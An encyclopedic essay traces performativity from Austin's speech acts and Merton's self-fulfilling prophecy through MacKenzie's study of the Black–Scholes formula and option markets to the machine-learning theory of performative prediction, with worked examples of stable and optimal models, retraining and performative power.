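# Performativity, from speech acts and option pricing to performative prediction and AI risk discourse

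## What performativity means, from speech acts to economic models

Performativity is the capacity of words, theories or predictions to change or create what they describe. A couple marry partly by saying certain words, a sound bank can fail because enough depositors expect it to, and traders who all rely on one formula may push prices towards the values it gives. The term comes from the philosopher of language J. L. Austin, who called a sentence "performative" when a speaker does something by saying it. Philosophers, gender theorists and sociologists of finance later took it up, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to predictive models whose deployment changes the data they predict. These uses involve different mechanisms, and much of the argument about performativity is about whether one word should cover them all.

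### Austin's performative utterances

Austin, an Oxford philosopher, worked out the idea in lectures at Harvard in 1955, which were published after his death as *How To Do Things with Words* (Austin, 1962). He began with an assumption that he thought philosophers had held for too long, that the purpose of a statement is to describe some state of affairs, truly or falsely. He called such descriptive utterances "constative" and looked for sentences that have the same grammar but do something other than describe.

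A borrower who tells a lender, "I promise to repay you on Friday," makes the promise by saying so, in the right circumstances. The sentence looks like a report, but there is no earlier promise for it to report. Austin called such a sentence a performative utterance. He said that it is neither true nor false, and that uttering it is, or is part of, doing an action. His examples also include saying "I do" at a wedding and betting someone sixpence that it will rain.

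Austin held that we promise by saying the words, not by a private act of commitment that the words merely announce, and he sided with the saying that "our word is our bond". A borrower who promises to repay but never means to has still promised, in bad faith, and we hold him to it. If his words only reported an inner act, he would have said something false and promised nothing, and every defaulter would have an excuse.

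Words alone are seldom enough, however. Austin listed six conditions for a performative utterance to succeed, though he did not claim that the list was final. There must be an accepted conventional procedure with a conventional effect, the people and circumstances must be right for it, and the participants must carry it out correctly and completely. If any of these four conditions fails, the act "misfires". For example, a married man who goes through another wedding ceremony does not marry again. The other two conditions concern sincerity. The participants must have the thoughts and intentions that the procedure calls for, and must act on them afterwards. If either of these fails, the act is an "abuse", but it still takes place. For example, a borrower who promises to repay a loan without intending to has still made a promise, though a hollow one. Austin also set aside words spoken on a stage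 or in a poem, which he regarded as "parasitic" on ordinary use.

The contrast between performing and stating proved hard to maintain because, as Austin came to insist, stating something is also performing an act. He therefore distinguished three things a speaker does with any utterance. The locutionary act is saying words with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does *in* saying them, such as promising, warning or ordering. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about *by* saying them, such as alarming or persuading someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012), these distinctions now have something like canonical status.

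In saying "I promise to repay you on Friday", the borrower promises. By saying it, he may reassure the lender or make the lender suspicious. Austin counted the borrower's new obligation as part of the promise itself and the reassurance as a possible consequence. A judge who heard the exchange could decide whether the borrower had promised, but not whether the lender felt reassured. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because even the illocutionary act needs some effect on its audience. The lender has to hear the words and take them as a promise. Austin also conceded that the "in saying" and "by saying" formulas are not a reliable test.

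The words are constitutive of the promise, since saying them is promising, but they are only causally linked to the lender's peace of mind. Almost any utterance can have causal effects, including a plain statement of fact, and Austin noted that such effects do not stop a statement from being true or false. A forecast that alarms its readers and changes what they do is therefore still a forecast that can be wrong.

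### Repetition: Derrida and Butler

A second line of thought started from the stage speeches and poems that Austin had excluded. In *Signature, Event, Context*, the French philosopher Derrida (1972) argued that this exclusion hid something essential, because a promise can succeed only if it can also be quoted. The borrower's words bind him only because the lender recognises a form that people have used before, and that same repeatability allows an actor to speak the line without owing anyone money. Intention still matters in Derrida's account, but it no longer governs everything the words do. Austin's requirement of an accepted procedure already implied some repetition, so the disagreement is narrower than Derrida's tone suggests. It concerns whether one can treat the "ordinary" case as basic and the quoted one as a deviation.

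The American philosopher Butler (1988), in *Performative Acts and Gender Constitution*, applied the idea of repetition to conduct. Butler argued that gender comes into being through "a stylized repetition of acts", including gestures and movements, under threat of social punishment for doing it wrongly, and does not express a fixed inner identity. Gender can therefore be altered through "a different sort of repeating". Butler developed the theory in *Gender Trouble* (1990) and *Bodies That Matter* (1993), and Kakoliris (2025), in *Judith Butler on Gender Performativity*, calls it pivotal in feminist and queer theory. The theory extended the term well beyond acts like promising, which takes one sentence and a recognised procedure, to gender, which on Butler's account takes years of mostly wordless practice by a great many people.

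### Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy

Sociologists had described a related process without Austin's vocabulary. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, told a parable about the Last National Bank, a sound institution in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms others, and the withdrawals cause the bank to fail. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false picture of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. He thought this peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He called the reverse case, a prediction that fails because people respond to it, a "suicidal prophecy". It is also known as a self-defeating prediction.

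The parable contains both kinds of effect. A deposit is a promise by the bank to repay, and that promise is constitutive. The rumour works causally, because merely saying that a bank is insolvent does not make it so, and this bank would have survived if its depositors had ignored the rumour.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, turned Merton's idea into a testable sequence. Someone believes that a thing has a certain property, acts on the belief, and by acting gives the thing that property. In a bank run the sequence repeats, as each withdrawal persuades more depositors that the bank will fail. Biggs added the counterfactual condition that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. He also required that at least some of the people involved misread what happened and take the outcome as proof that the belief was right all along. British drivers keep left because they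 expect others to do so, but they know that this is the reason, so Biggs did not count the convention as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

It is difficult to tell the two sequences apart, because banks also fail when they really are insolvent. Biggs reported that economic historians check whether a bank's earlier finances or outside economic shocks predict its failure, and that a self-fulfilling panic is plausible only if neither does. Experimenters can test for the effect more easily. They can tell teachers that certain pupils, chosen at random, show unusual promise, and compare pupils' results at the end of the year.

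### From economic theory to markets

In 1998 the French sociologist Michel Callon made the corresponding claim about an entire discipline, writing that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". By economics he meant any activity that helps people to understand, analyse or equip markets, not just academic work. He argued that buyers and sellers can calculate only after someone has settled what counts in the calculation. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, traders could buy and sell unharvested wheat only once inspectors and exchanges had defined standard grades of it.

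MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, restated this broad thesis so that evidence could support or undermine it. The title adapts the economist Milton Friedman's description of theory as an engine for analysing the world, but MacKenzie, a sociologist of science, meant an engine that alters it. He distinguished four cases.

| Type | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic performativity | People outside academic economics use some part of it | US auctions of radio spectrum drew on game theory |
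| Effective performativity | The use makes a difference to what happens | Chicago-trained economists applied free-market theory to policy in Chile |
| Barnesian performativity | The use makes the economy more like the theory | Index funds brought investors closer to holding one common portfolio, as a leading model predicted |
| Counterperformativity | The use makes the economy less like the theory | Portfolio insurance, a product of option theory, may have worsened the 1987 crash, after which option prices fitted the theory less well |

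Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity are both kinds of effective performativity, which is a kind of generic performativity. MacKenzie's standard example of Barnesian performativity is the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options.

Each step inwards requires more evidence. Anyone can observe that officials consulted game theorists about the spectrum auctions, but the process might have ended the same way without the theory. *Questioning the performativity thesis* (2009) examined those auctions and found that they neither made auction theory true in any meaningful sense nor were a telling example of performativity in a weaker sense. It concluded that Callon had promised more than he could deliver. One case cannot settle a thesis about economics in general, but it does show that the use of a theory is, on its own, little evidence of the theory's effect.

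Biggs treated "Barnesian performativity" as a new name for Merton's idea, a complaint MacKenzie had anticipated. In Merton's examples a false or arbitrary belief comes true, and MacKenzie denied that any formula could succeed in this way. If an algebraic slip had given option prices at half or double their proper value, traders who used them would have steadily lost money to others who exploited the error, and the formula would not have lasted. He also pointed out that a model built into software or routine procedures can have effects even if its users doubt it or have never heard of it. This second point is stronger, because Biggs's sequence begins with a belief and so doesn't cover a trader who follows a screen without believing in the model behind it.

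### Mäki's objection

The philosopher of economics Uskali Mäki accepted that economic theories have consequences but objected to calling this "performativity". In *Performativity*, Mäki (2013) argued that MacKenzie and Callon had blurred the difference between constitution and causation. Saying "I promise" constitutes a promise, whereas publishing a pricing formula can affect prices only if people learn the formula, find it persuasive, calculate with it and trade on the results. Any of these steps could fail. Mäki wrote that, strictly speaking, the economy is shaped by people rather than theories.

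He added that a promise is complete once made, while Barnesian performativity comes in degrees, since the world need only become more like the model. Someone who promises to pay 100 euros tomorrow has promised exactly that, not 75 euros or something close to a promise. MacKenzie's own example of the mistaken formula supports this contrast, because a formula that is wrong by a factor of two fails, whereas a borrower who promises half or double the sum has still fully made a promise.

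The philosopher Francesco Guala had tried to defend the analogy with a wedding by suggesting that economics offers people a norm of self-interested behaviour, much as a priest's words create duties for a couple. Mäki answered that the priest's words create the marriage, whereas describing a perfectly rational agent creates no such agents. The description may encourage some listeners to behave that way, but that too is a causal effect. He also thought the looser usage was too broad. Engineers use physics and this affects their bridges, so on MacKenzie's definitions physics would "perform" bridges.

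MacKenzie had already dropped the label "Austinian", which he once used for cases where a model's use makes it truer. Readers took it as a reference to linguistic philosophy, but he wanted to invoke sociology. He renamed the category after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who had stressed self-validating loops in social life. For example, a piece of paper is money if people collectively treat it as money. MacKenzie also argued that linguistic philosophy alone makes performative utterances look like "magic", because their success depends on social conditions. For an option-pricing model, these included the authority of economics and the model's simplicity and public availability.

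Mäki replied that Austin's conditions were social from the start. They require people of the right status to say the right words in the right circumstances, all according to convention. He also observed that MacKenzie had changed the name but not the definition. Austin's lectures support Mäki's claim that the conditions are social. Barnes's examples do not help MacKenzie much either. In one, a monarch makes Robin Hood an outlaw by declaring him one, which is an ordinary performative utterance.

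MacKenzie's question about markets remains open, and Mäki expressly did not address its empirical side. But his objection changes what evidence is needed. One can show that a borrower promised by checking the words and the circumstances, but showing that a theory altered a market requires evidence of cause and effect at each link between them, even though some links, such as the signing of contracts, are themselves performative utterances. Because the wider usage has taken hold, it is safest to keep the word "performativity" and state in each case whether the effect is constitutive or causal.

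### Neighbouring ideas and three questions

Three ideas from economics and finance often appear alongside performativity. Reflexivity, as the investor George Soros uses the term, is a loop in which market participants' fallible views change prices and business conditions, which then change those views. It doesn't require a formal theory. The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, is that statistical relationships estimated under one government policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their expectations to the new policy. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. This resembles counterperformativity, but it concerns an indicator and need not involve a theory.

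MacKenzie's categories translate into three questions that one can put to any claim of performativity, whether it concerns a theory, a forecast or a model:

1. **Did anyone use it?** Records and interviews can often answer this, but one must also look inside procedures and software, where a theory may be at work without its users' knowledge.
2. **Did its use change the target?** This calls for a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and outside experiments the comparison usually involves some judgement.
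3. **Did the target move towards the description or away from it?** Here one has to measure the fit before and after people adopted the theory. A closer fit is consistent with Barnesian performativity but does not prove it, since the theory may have been right from the beginning, or the world may have changed for some other reason.

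## Historical evidence on the Black–Scholes formula and option prices

MacKenzie's main example of Barnesian performativity, in which using a theory makes the world more like the theory, comes from the market for share options. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price (the strike price) on or before a given date. A put option gives the right to sell. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the price of a call, and Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, published another derivation. Researchers can compare option prices from before and after the formula was published, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern options exchange, which opened the same year.

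### The hedging argument

Take a share that trades at 100, and a call option on it with a strike price of 100 and three months to run. If the share ends at 110 the option pays 10, and if it ends below 100 the option pays nothing. The formula also needs the share's volatility, which is the standard deviation of its returns over a year. With an interest rate of zero, the price of the call is

C = S·N(d₁) − K·N(d₂), where d₁ = ln(S/K)/(σ√T) + σ√T/2 and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

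S is the share price, K the strike price, σ the volatility and T the time to expiry in years. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If volatility is 20%, σ√T is 0.1, so d₁ is 0.05 and d₂ is −0.05. The price is 100 × (0.51994 − 0.48006), or about 3.99. The calculation does not depend on whether the share is likely to rise.

Suppose the option trades at 5. A trader sells it and buys 0.52 of a share, borrowing the other 47 she needs. She buys 0.52, which is N(d₁), because a small rise in the share price raises the option's value by about 0.52 times as much, so her gain on the share offsets her loss on the option. As the share price moves, she has to adjust her holding, to about 0.70 of a share if the price soon rises to 105, or 0.32 if it falls to 95. These adjustments cost her money because she buys after rises and sells after falls. If the formula's assumptions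 hold, her trading will leave her 3.99 short of what she owes the option's holder, whichever way the share price moves. She received 5 for the option, so she keeps about 1.01.

Other traders who see this profit will sell the option too. To find buyers, they have to accept 4.80, then 4.50, until the price is close to 3.99 plus the cost of trading and selling is no longer worthwhile. If the option were too cheap, traders would buy it and sell borrowed shares (short selling), and their buying would push the option's price up.

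The trader has to assume that she can borrow and sell short freely, trade at almost no cost and adjust her holding before the price jumps. She must also be right about volatility, because at 25% the formula gives 4.98 and her profit disappears. She can run the formula in reverse to find the volatility that produces the market price, which traders call the implied volatility. For a price of 5, it is about 25%. According to the formula, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices. When they differ, a trader can sell the more expensive option and buy the cheaper one. This trade, known as spreading, depends much less on her own forecast of volatility.

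### From a rough fit to a close one

In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) traced the history of the Chicago exchange through interviews, its institutional record and published price tests. They concluded that markets had changed in ways that made option theory's assumptions more accurate, and that traders had used the theory in arbitrage, the practice of profiting from price discrepancies. In their account, the theory had not described price patterns that already existed.

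MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, recounts economists' tests of the formula against option prices in chronological order. Before 1973, dealers in New York traded options in a small, informal market. Black and Scholes tested their formula against contracts in one broker's diaries and found only an approximate fit. Sellers generally got favourable prices, and the errors varied systematically with the volatility of the share. Dan Galai, a student of Scholes, found that when the Chicago exchange opened, prices there differed from the formula by more than they had in New York.

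According to MacKenzie, the differences between the formula's prices and market prices in Chicago were too small to matter economically by the second half of the 1970s. The economist Mark Rubinstein ran the most thorough tests, using trades and quotes for the exchange's thirty most active option classes between August 1976 and August 1978. He later estimated that the typical error for options on the main US share index was under 1% in 1986. However, some economists were still publishing tests in 1982 that showed a poor fit for share options.

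The formula no longer fitted option prices closely after the crash of October 1987. Since then, index options that pay out after a steep fall have had higher implied volatilities than other index options, a pattern known as the volatility skew. If share prices followed a lognormal random walk, as the formula assumes, the fall in index futures on 19 October would have had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Traders had good reason to stop relying on that assumption, but MacKenzie noted that the skew is too large to be fully explained by this correction. He tentatively suggested that the skew is also a collective defence, because higher prices for crash protection reduce the risk of ruin for the firms that sell it.

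### How theory could have moved prices

The formula first reached the trading floor on paper sheets of theoretical option values, which Black sold. Traders who carried the sheets could act on the formula without calculating anything. Others sometimes mocked these traders as not man enough to trade without help, according to *The Scottish Verdict*, the sociologist Kieran Healy's (2006) review of MacKenzie's book. The sheets show that people used the theory, but they could change prices only if someone traded on them.

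Arbitrage is therefore the central mechanism, and spreading is MacKenzie's best evidence for it. Rubinstein tested the formula by checking whether implied volatility was the same at every strike price. Traders with Black's sheets looked for options that broke this pattern, then sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones, which tended to remove the discrepancies Rubinstein would later look for. This evidence is more persuasive than a general improvement in fit because it explains why prices passed a particular test.

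Cheaper and freer trading also brought the market closer to the formula's assumptions. In 1973 commissions were high, and a Federal Reserve rule called Regulation T stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit. Short sellers usually lost most or all of the interest on their sale proceeds. These obstacles shrank over the following decades, largely because of new technology and a political movement for free markets. Most of that would probably have happened without the formula, but it did directly help market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell. They gained an exemption from Regulation T as long as their shareholdings stayed close to the formula's hedging ratio, 0.52 of a share in the example. MacKenzie called this "a delightfully direct loop of performativity", since the model helped make one of its assumptions true.

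The fourth mechanism is legitimacy. Many Americans had long regarded options as gambling, and several states had banned them. Burton Rissman, the Chicago exchange's counsel, told MacKenzie that the formula made this objection "fall away" by presenting the business as efficient pricing. One lawyer's recollection is weak evidence for such a large claim, and the exchange itself may deserve some of the credit. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Economic Evaluation of Organized Options Markets*, wrote that the creation of listed options had given them "new respectability" as investments. *Creation of a market network*, a history of the exchange's approval, found that between 1968 and 1973 the US securities regulator went from seeing the proposal as a threat to seeing it as an asset. Much of this change came before Black and Scholes published, although they had circulated drafts from 1970.

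### The crises of 1987 and 1998

Portfolio insurance is the proposed case of counterperformativity, in which using a theory makes the world less like the theory. Rubinstein and his colleague Hayne Leland had developed portfolio insurance from option theory to protect a fund against a falling market. Instead of buying put options, the fund copied them by trading. In the earlier example, a fund that wanted to insure a share at 100 would hold 0.52 of a share and keep the rest in cash. If the price soon fell to 95, it would cut the holding to 0.32.

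This may work well for one small fund. But the official task force that investigated the crash estimated that funds had insured $60–90 billion of shares in this way, and in a falling market they all had to sell at once. Their sales, mostly of index futures, could push prices down further and so require more sales. The theory assumed that prices moved smoothly and that no trader's orders affected them, but its heavy use may have helped to cause a sudden fall in prices.

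On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones industrial average fell 22.6%. The S&P 500 index lost about 20%, while futures on it, which should have moved in step, lost 29%. The larger fall in futures is consistent with heavy selling by portfolio insurers, but other panicked sellers could also have caused it. Share prices also fell sharply that month in countries where few funds used portfolio insurance, which suggests that it at most amplified the US crash. The role of portfolio insurance in creating the skew is no more certain. Whatever caused the crash, it frightened traders. By that evening, buyers of index futures owed sellers twenty times what changed hands on a normal day, and the firms that kept trading going on the New York Stock Exchange had used up two-thirds of their capital, as MacKenzie recounted in *An Engine, Not a Camera*.

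MacKenzie put most of the blame for the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 on imitation. Other firms had copied the fund's trades or found the same ones for themselves, and when Russia defaulted on its debt that August, many of them sold similar holdings together. Prices that should have converged moved further apart, and the fund lost 44% of its capital in a month. Scholes and Robert C. Merton were partners in the fund, but MacKenzie did not blame an error in the Black–Scholes formula or suppose that the partners had mistaken their models for reality. John Meriwether, who founded the fund, had told him that mathematics was helpful in arbitrage but that knowing how market institutions worked was "more important".

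Models played a part in the crisis because they helped the fund find and hedge its trades, but the limits of arbitrage explain it better than any one formula does. A trader who sells an option at 5 may be right that it is worth 3.99 and still go bankrupt if its price rises to 8 before falling to that value.

### Option prices before the formula

If traders already priced options in much the same way before 1973, there was less for the formula to change. In *Option markets and implied volatility*, Mixon (2009) compared weekly newspaper quotes for options on 17 American stocks between 1873 and 1875 with prices for options on 20 heavily traded stocks between 2001 and 2004. The main patterns were the same in both periods. For example, options on more volatile stocks had higher implied volatilities, and implied volatility tended to rise when a share fell. Dealers were also hedging long before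 the formula. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1902 that London dealers who sold a call immediately bought half the shares it covered, which is very close to the 0.52 in the example.

In one respect, however, prices had come much closer to the formula. In the 1870s implied volatility averaged 49.7%, about double the shares' actual volatility of 24.7%. In the modern sample, implied volatility averaged 43.1% and actual volatility 37.8%. Mixon estimated that for a share with 30% volatility, implied volatility would have been 54% in the nineteenth century and 36% in the twenty-first. At those levels, a one-month at-the-money call on a share priced at 100 would have cost about 6.20 in the nineteenth century and about 4.10 in the twenty-first, compared with the formula's price of 3.45.

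To find out when this gap closed, Mixon followed options on McDonald's shares from 1971 to 1990. The gap fell when the Chicago exchange opened, from an average of 16.2 percentage points before to 1.2 afterwards. He saw no similar break when Texas Instruments advertised a calculator that could work out Black–Scholes values. He concluded that the exchange was the main cause of the fall in prices, though he also counted the episode as Barnesian performativity. His evidence supports the claim about the exchange better than the claim about performativity, since prices could have fallen simply because more people could sell options.

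Mixon's result appears to conflict with Galai's finding that the fit was worse in Chicago at first, but both could be right because they measured different things. Mixon followed the general level of prices for one company's options, while Galai tested whether individual prices matched the formula. The exchange could have lowered the general level at once while traders took several years to correct discrepancies between options. Mixon's figures from before the exchange opened also come from dealers' advertisements, which may have overstated what customers paid.

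Evidence from Johannesburg also suggests that traders did not need the formula to price options sensibly. In *Derivative Pricing 60 Years before Black–Scholes* (2006), Lyndon Moore and Steve Juh compared the formula's prices with those of warrants, a kind of long-dated call option, traded there between 1909 and 1922. They concluded that investors already had an intuitive grasp of what determines an option's value. The formula could still have made traders' prices more consistent once they adopted it.

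Espen Haug and Nassim Taleb, who had both traded options, went further in 2011 and argued that traders never use the Black–Scholes–Merton formula. On their account, traders rely on rules of thumb that are much older than the theory, and on the fixed relationship between the prices of puts and calls. A trader who enters a different volatility for each strike price has abandoned the model and uses the formula only as convenient arithmetic. This fairly describes trading since 1987, but the claim that traders never use the formula is hard to reconcile with the 1970s, when traders bought Black's sheets and used his values to decide which options to buy and sell.

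### Was the formula simply right?

A simpler explanation of the improving fit is that the formula was correct and traders gradually learned it. MacKenzie replied that the fit worsened after 1987, which should not happen if the formula is simply true. His reply answers the claim that the formula was permanently right, but it does not show that traders' use of the formula produced the earlier fit. The formula may have suited the calm markets of the late 1970s but not later markets in which traders feared a crash.

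Healy accepted that traders' use of the formula had narrowed the gap between theory and prices, but asked why it had worked. Traders could have tested and applied a wrong formula in the same way, but it would not have lasted, as MacKenzie had granted. Healy therefore called Black–Scholes a genuine discovery about how to trade within the rules of these markets, and compared it to a winning trick that changes a game once the players have seen it. He thought ordinary politics and institution-building explained much of the rest. He also observed that MacKenzie seemed at crucial points to lean towards the Scottish verdict of "not proven" about his own evidence.

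Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, denied that the model had ever become self-fulfilling, and took the 1987 crash as proof that the financial world had never matched its underlying theory. He is right about the assumption of a lognormal random walk, which MacKenzie conceded had not become truer. But option prices can match a formula for ten years while one of its assumptions is false. Brisset's objection therefore rules out the claim that the whole theory came true, but not the narrower claim that traders brought prices into line with it for a time.

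That narrower claim is plausible, but there is no control group to test it against. Interviews and surviving price sheets can show that traders used the formula, and price records can show that the fit improved, but the exchange, cheaper trading and the formula all arrived within a few years, so their effects are hard to separate. MacKenzie himself wrote, in a passage that Healy quoted, that "there is no way of being certain" that the use of the models had improved their fit. A comparison within the market would be better evidence. For instance, if options on Black's sheets had moved toward the formula's prices sooner than similar options that were not listed there, it would be much harder to credit the exchange alone for the improved fit.

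## Mathematical theory and platform measurements of performative prediction

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so invalidate it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied that a public forecast can be correct if it allows for the reaction. For example, suppose a candidate will win 40% of the vote plus a fifth of the share a pollster forecasts, because some voters like to back a winner. A forecast of 40% would be wrong, because she would then win 48%, but a forecast of 50% would be correct.

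*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) sets out the general argument. Let ŷ be the forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome that follows it, both between 0 and 1. Suppose R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Since a forecast of 0 cannot be too high and a forecast of 1 cannot be too low, some forecast must be exactly right. This proves only that a correct forecast exists. There may be several, and to find one the pollster would have to know how voters react.

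### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this idea into machine learning, where developers usually assume that a model's predictions do not change the data. A bank's model breaks this assumption if the bank charges higher interest to applicants the model rates as risky, because the extra cost makes them more likely to default. The effect is causal, since a poor rating is not itself a default.

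The framework uses θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. A model's performative risk is its average loss, or error, on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here Z is a data point and ℓ is the loss. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of the available models. A performatively stable model best fits the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The basic framework assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. It also covers only the effects of a model's predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledged that it therefore leaves out the practice of using a theory, which MacKenzie studied.

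Perdomo and colleagues illustrated the difference with a biased coin. Each coin has a label X of +1 or −1, and the model predicts that it will land heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The results below use μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1.

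| Model | θ | Forecast chance of heads when X = 1 | True chance | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feedback (θ = μ) | 0.2 | 70% | 72% | 0.2020 |
| Stable (θ = μ/(1 − ε)) | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Optimal (θ = μ/(1 − 2ε)) | 0.25 | 75% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The optimal model has a lower loss than the stable model, even though the stable model's forecasts are accurate and the optimal model overstates the chance of heads by 2.5 percentage points. This is partly because the exaggerated forecast pushes the coin further from 50:50, which makes it easier to predict. The unavoidable part of the loss falls from 0.2006 to 0.1994, while the exaggeration adds back only 0.0006.

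A different weakness of a stable model is that the data collected while it is in use can never be evidence against it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compared stable models to echo chambers. A bank that charges risky applicants more may find that they default as often as its model predicted, but its records will not show how many would have repaid at a lower rate.

### When retraining works

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. A forecaster who starts with θ = 0 in the coin example and retrains after each round will get 0.2, then 0.22, then 0.222, and will soon be very close to the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β, where:

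- **ε (sensitivity)** limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε, measured by the average distance one would have to shift probability to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- **β (smoothness)** limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change.
- **γ (strong convexity)** is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model.

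Suppose two models differ by one unit. The data they produce differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most εβ at any point. Each slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, so the minimums of the two losses are at most εβ/γ apart. Retraining moves each model to the minimum of its loss, so the two models end up closer together if εβ/γ is less than 1. If the ratio is one half, ten rounds of retraining cut a model's distance from the stable one to less than a thousandth of what it was.

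Retraining can fail when people react too strongly to the forecasts. For example, a navigation app might forecast the chance of congestion on a road. If the forecast is below ½, drivers crowd onto the road and block it, and if it is above ½, they all stay away. After a jam, the retrained model forecasts 1 and the road empties, so the next model forecasts 0 and the road jams again. The forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever and are wrong every time. No stable model exists, and the argument from the 1950s does not apply because the outcome jumps at ½. The app does best by forecasting ½, which gives a loss of 0.25, compared with 1 under retraining.

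Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. One condition is that the loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters, which is not true of large neural networks. They also proved that stable models are close to optimal ones when the loss is strongly convex and does not change too quickly with the data, and the feedback is weak. In such cases, simply retraining gives a developer a model that performs almost as well as the optimal one.

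### People who adapt to the model

Strategic classification is a special case in which people change their own data to get a better result. For example, after a bank announces a credit-scoring rule, applicants change whatever the rule rewards, as long as the benefit outweighs the effort and expense. The bank's best choice, given that applicants will respond, is the performatively optimal model, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium.

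Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with a public credit-scoring dataset. The simulated applicants could adjust some features, such as the number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age, and the adjustments did not affect whether they would default. Retraining stabilized within a few rounds when applicants could change their features only slightly, but never did when they could change them a great deal. The simulation agrees with the theorem, but the researchers programmed the applicants' responses, so it is not evidence of how real borrowers behave.

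Theorists usually assume that everyone responds with perfect rationality. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Meena Jagadeesan and others found that stable models can cease to exist if even a small share of people do not respond strategically. They also found that the optimal rule under the usual assumption tends to place the greatest burden on the people it classifies. A bank that expects applicants to game its rule will set a higher bar, which honest applicants must also clear.

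### Searching for the optimal model

A developer can check whether a model is stable by deploying it, collecting data and retraining. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that checking whether the model is optimal is much harder, because the developer would have to compare it with every other possible model, each on the data it would produce. The survey therefore classifies problems by how much the developer knows about D(θ). With a good enough simulation of people's reactions, a developer could find a nearly optimal model without experimenting on anyone.

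Without such a simulation, developers can try to model the reaction from past data. They need records of people's predictions and outcomes, and ideally some random variation in the predictions. Otherwise they may not be able to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the information behind it. For example, if a school helps every pupil its model rates as likely to drop out, it cannot tell from its records how those pupils would have fared if they had been rated less likely to drop out. If developers assume the wrong kind of reaction, more data will not remove the resulting error.

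Another approach is to deploy slightly different versions of a model, estimate the gradient of the performative risk (the direction in which it rises fastest), and adjust the model's parameters in the opposite direction. This requires no theory of how people react, but it reliably finds the optimum only if the performative risk has a single local minimum. Perdomo and colleagues showed that this condition can fail even when the ordinary loss is well behaved.

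The developer can also explore more widely by deploying very different models. Each deployment reveals a distribution of data on which the developer can score other models too. If there is a known limit on how fast the data can shift, the developer can rule out some models without deploying them. But the number of deployments needed can grow very quickly with the number of parameters, and each one affects real people, so a bank, for example, could hardly try hundreds of lending rules to find the one that makes defaults most predictable.

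Most of this theory assumes that developers can observe the whole population, or draw a fresh sample after each change. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when developers have only one sample and the people in it also react to the model's predictions. Suppose a company tests a navigation model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers react in ways that make the predictions right while everyone else reacts in ways that make them wrong, so the test overstates the model's accuracy.

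Rodemann and colleagues illustrated their results with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. Job centres that use a model to predict long-term unemployment can offer training to the people most at risk, which may help them find work and make the prediction wrong. As the model sends more people to training, the guarantee on how well its performance will carry over to the whole population weakens. They described this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. The bounds are for the worst case, so the actual errors may be much smaller.

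### Performative power and online search

The strength of these effects depends on who makes the prediction. A navigation app with millions of users can create a traffic jam, but one with a hundred users cannot. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner turned this observation into a measure in *Performative Power* (2022). A platform's performative power is the largest average change in its users' data that it could cause by taking one of a given set of actions:

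P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

F is the set of actions, and U is the set of users included in the sum. For each user u, z(u) is the person's current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the platform took action f, and dist is the distance between them. "Sup" means the largest value, or the limit the values approach if there is no largest one. Performative power depends on which actions, users and outcomes an investigator chooses. The effect of any single action in the set gives a lower bound, which an investigator can measure without knowing why users respond as they do. In a simple model of competition, two firms offering perfectly interchangeable services have no performative power, because users can leave either one without loss.

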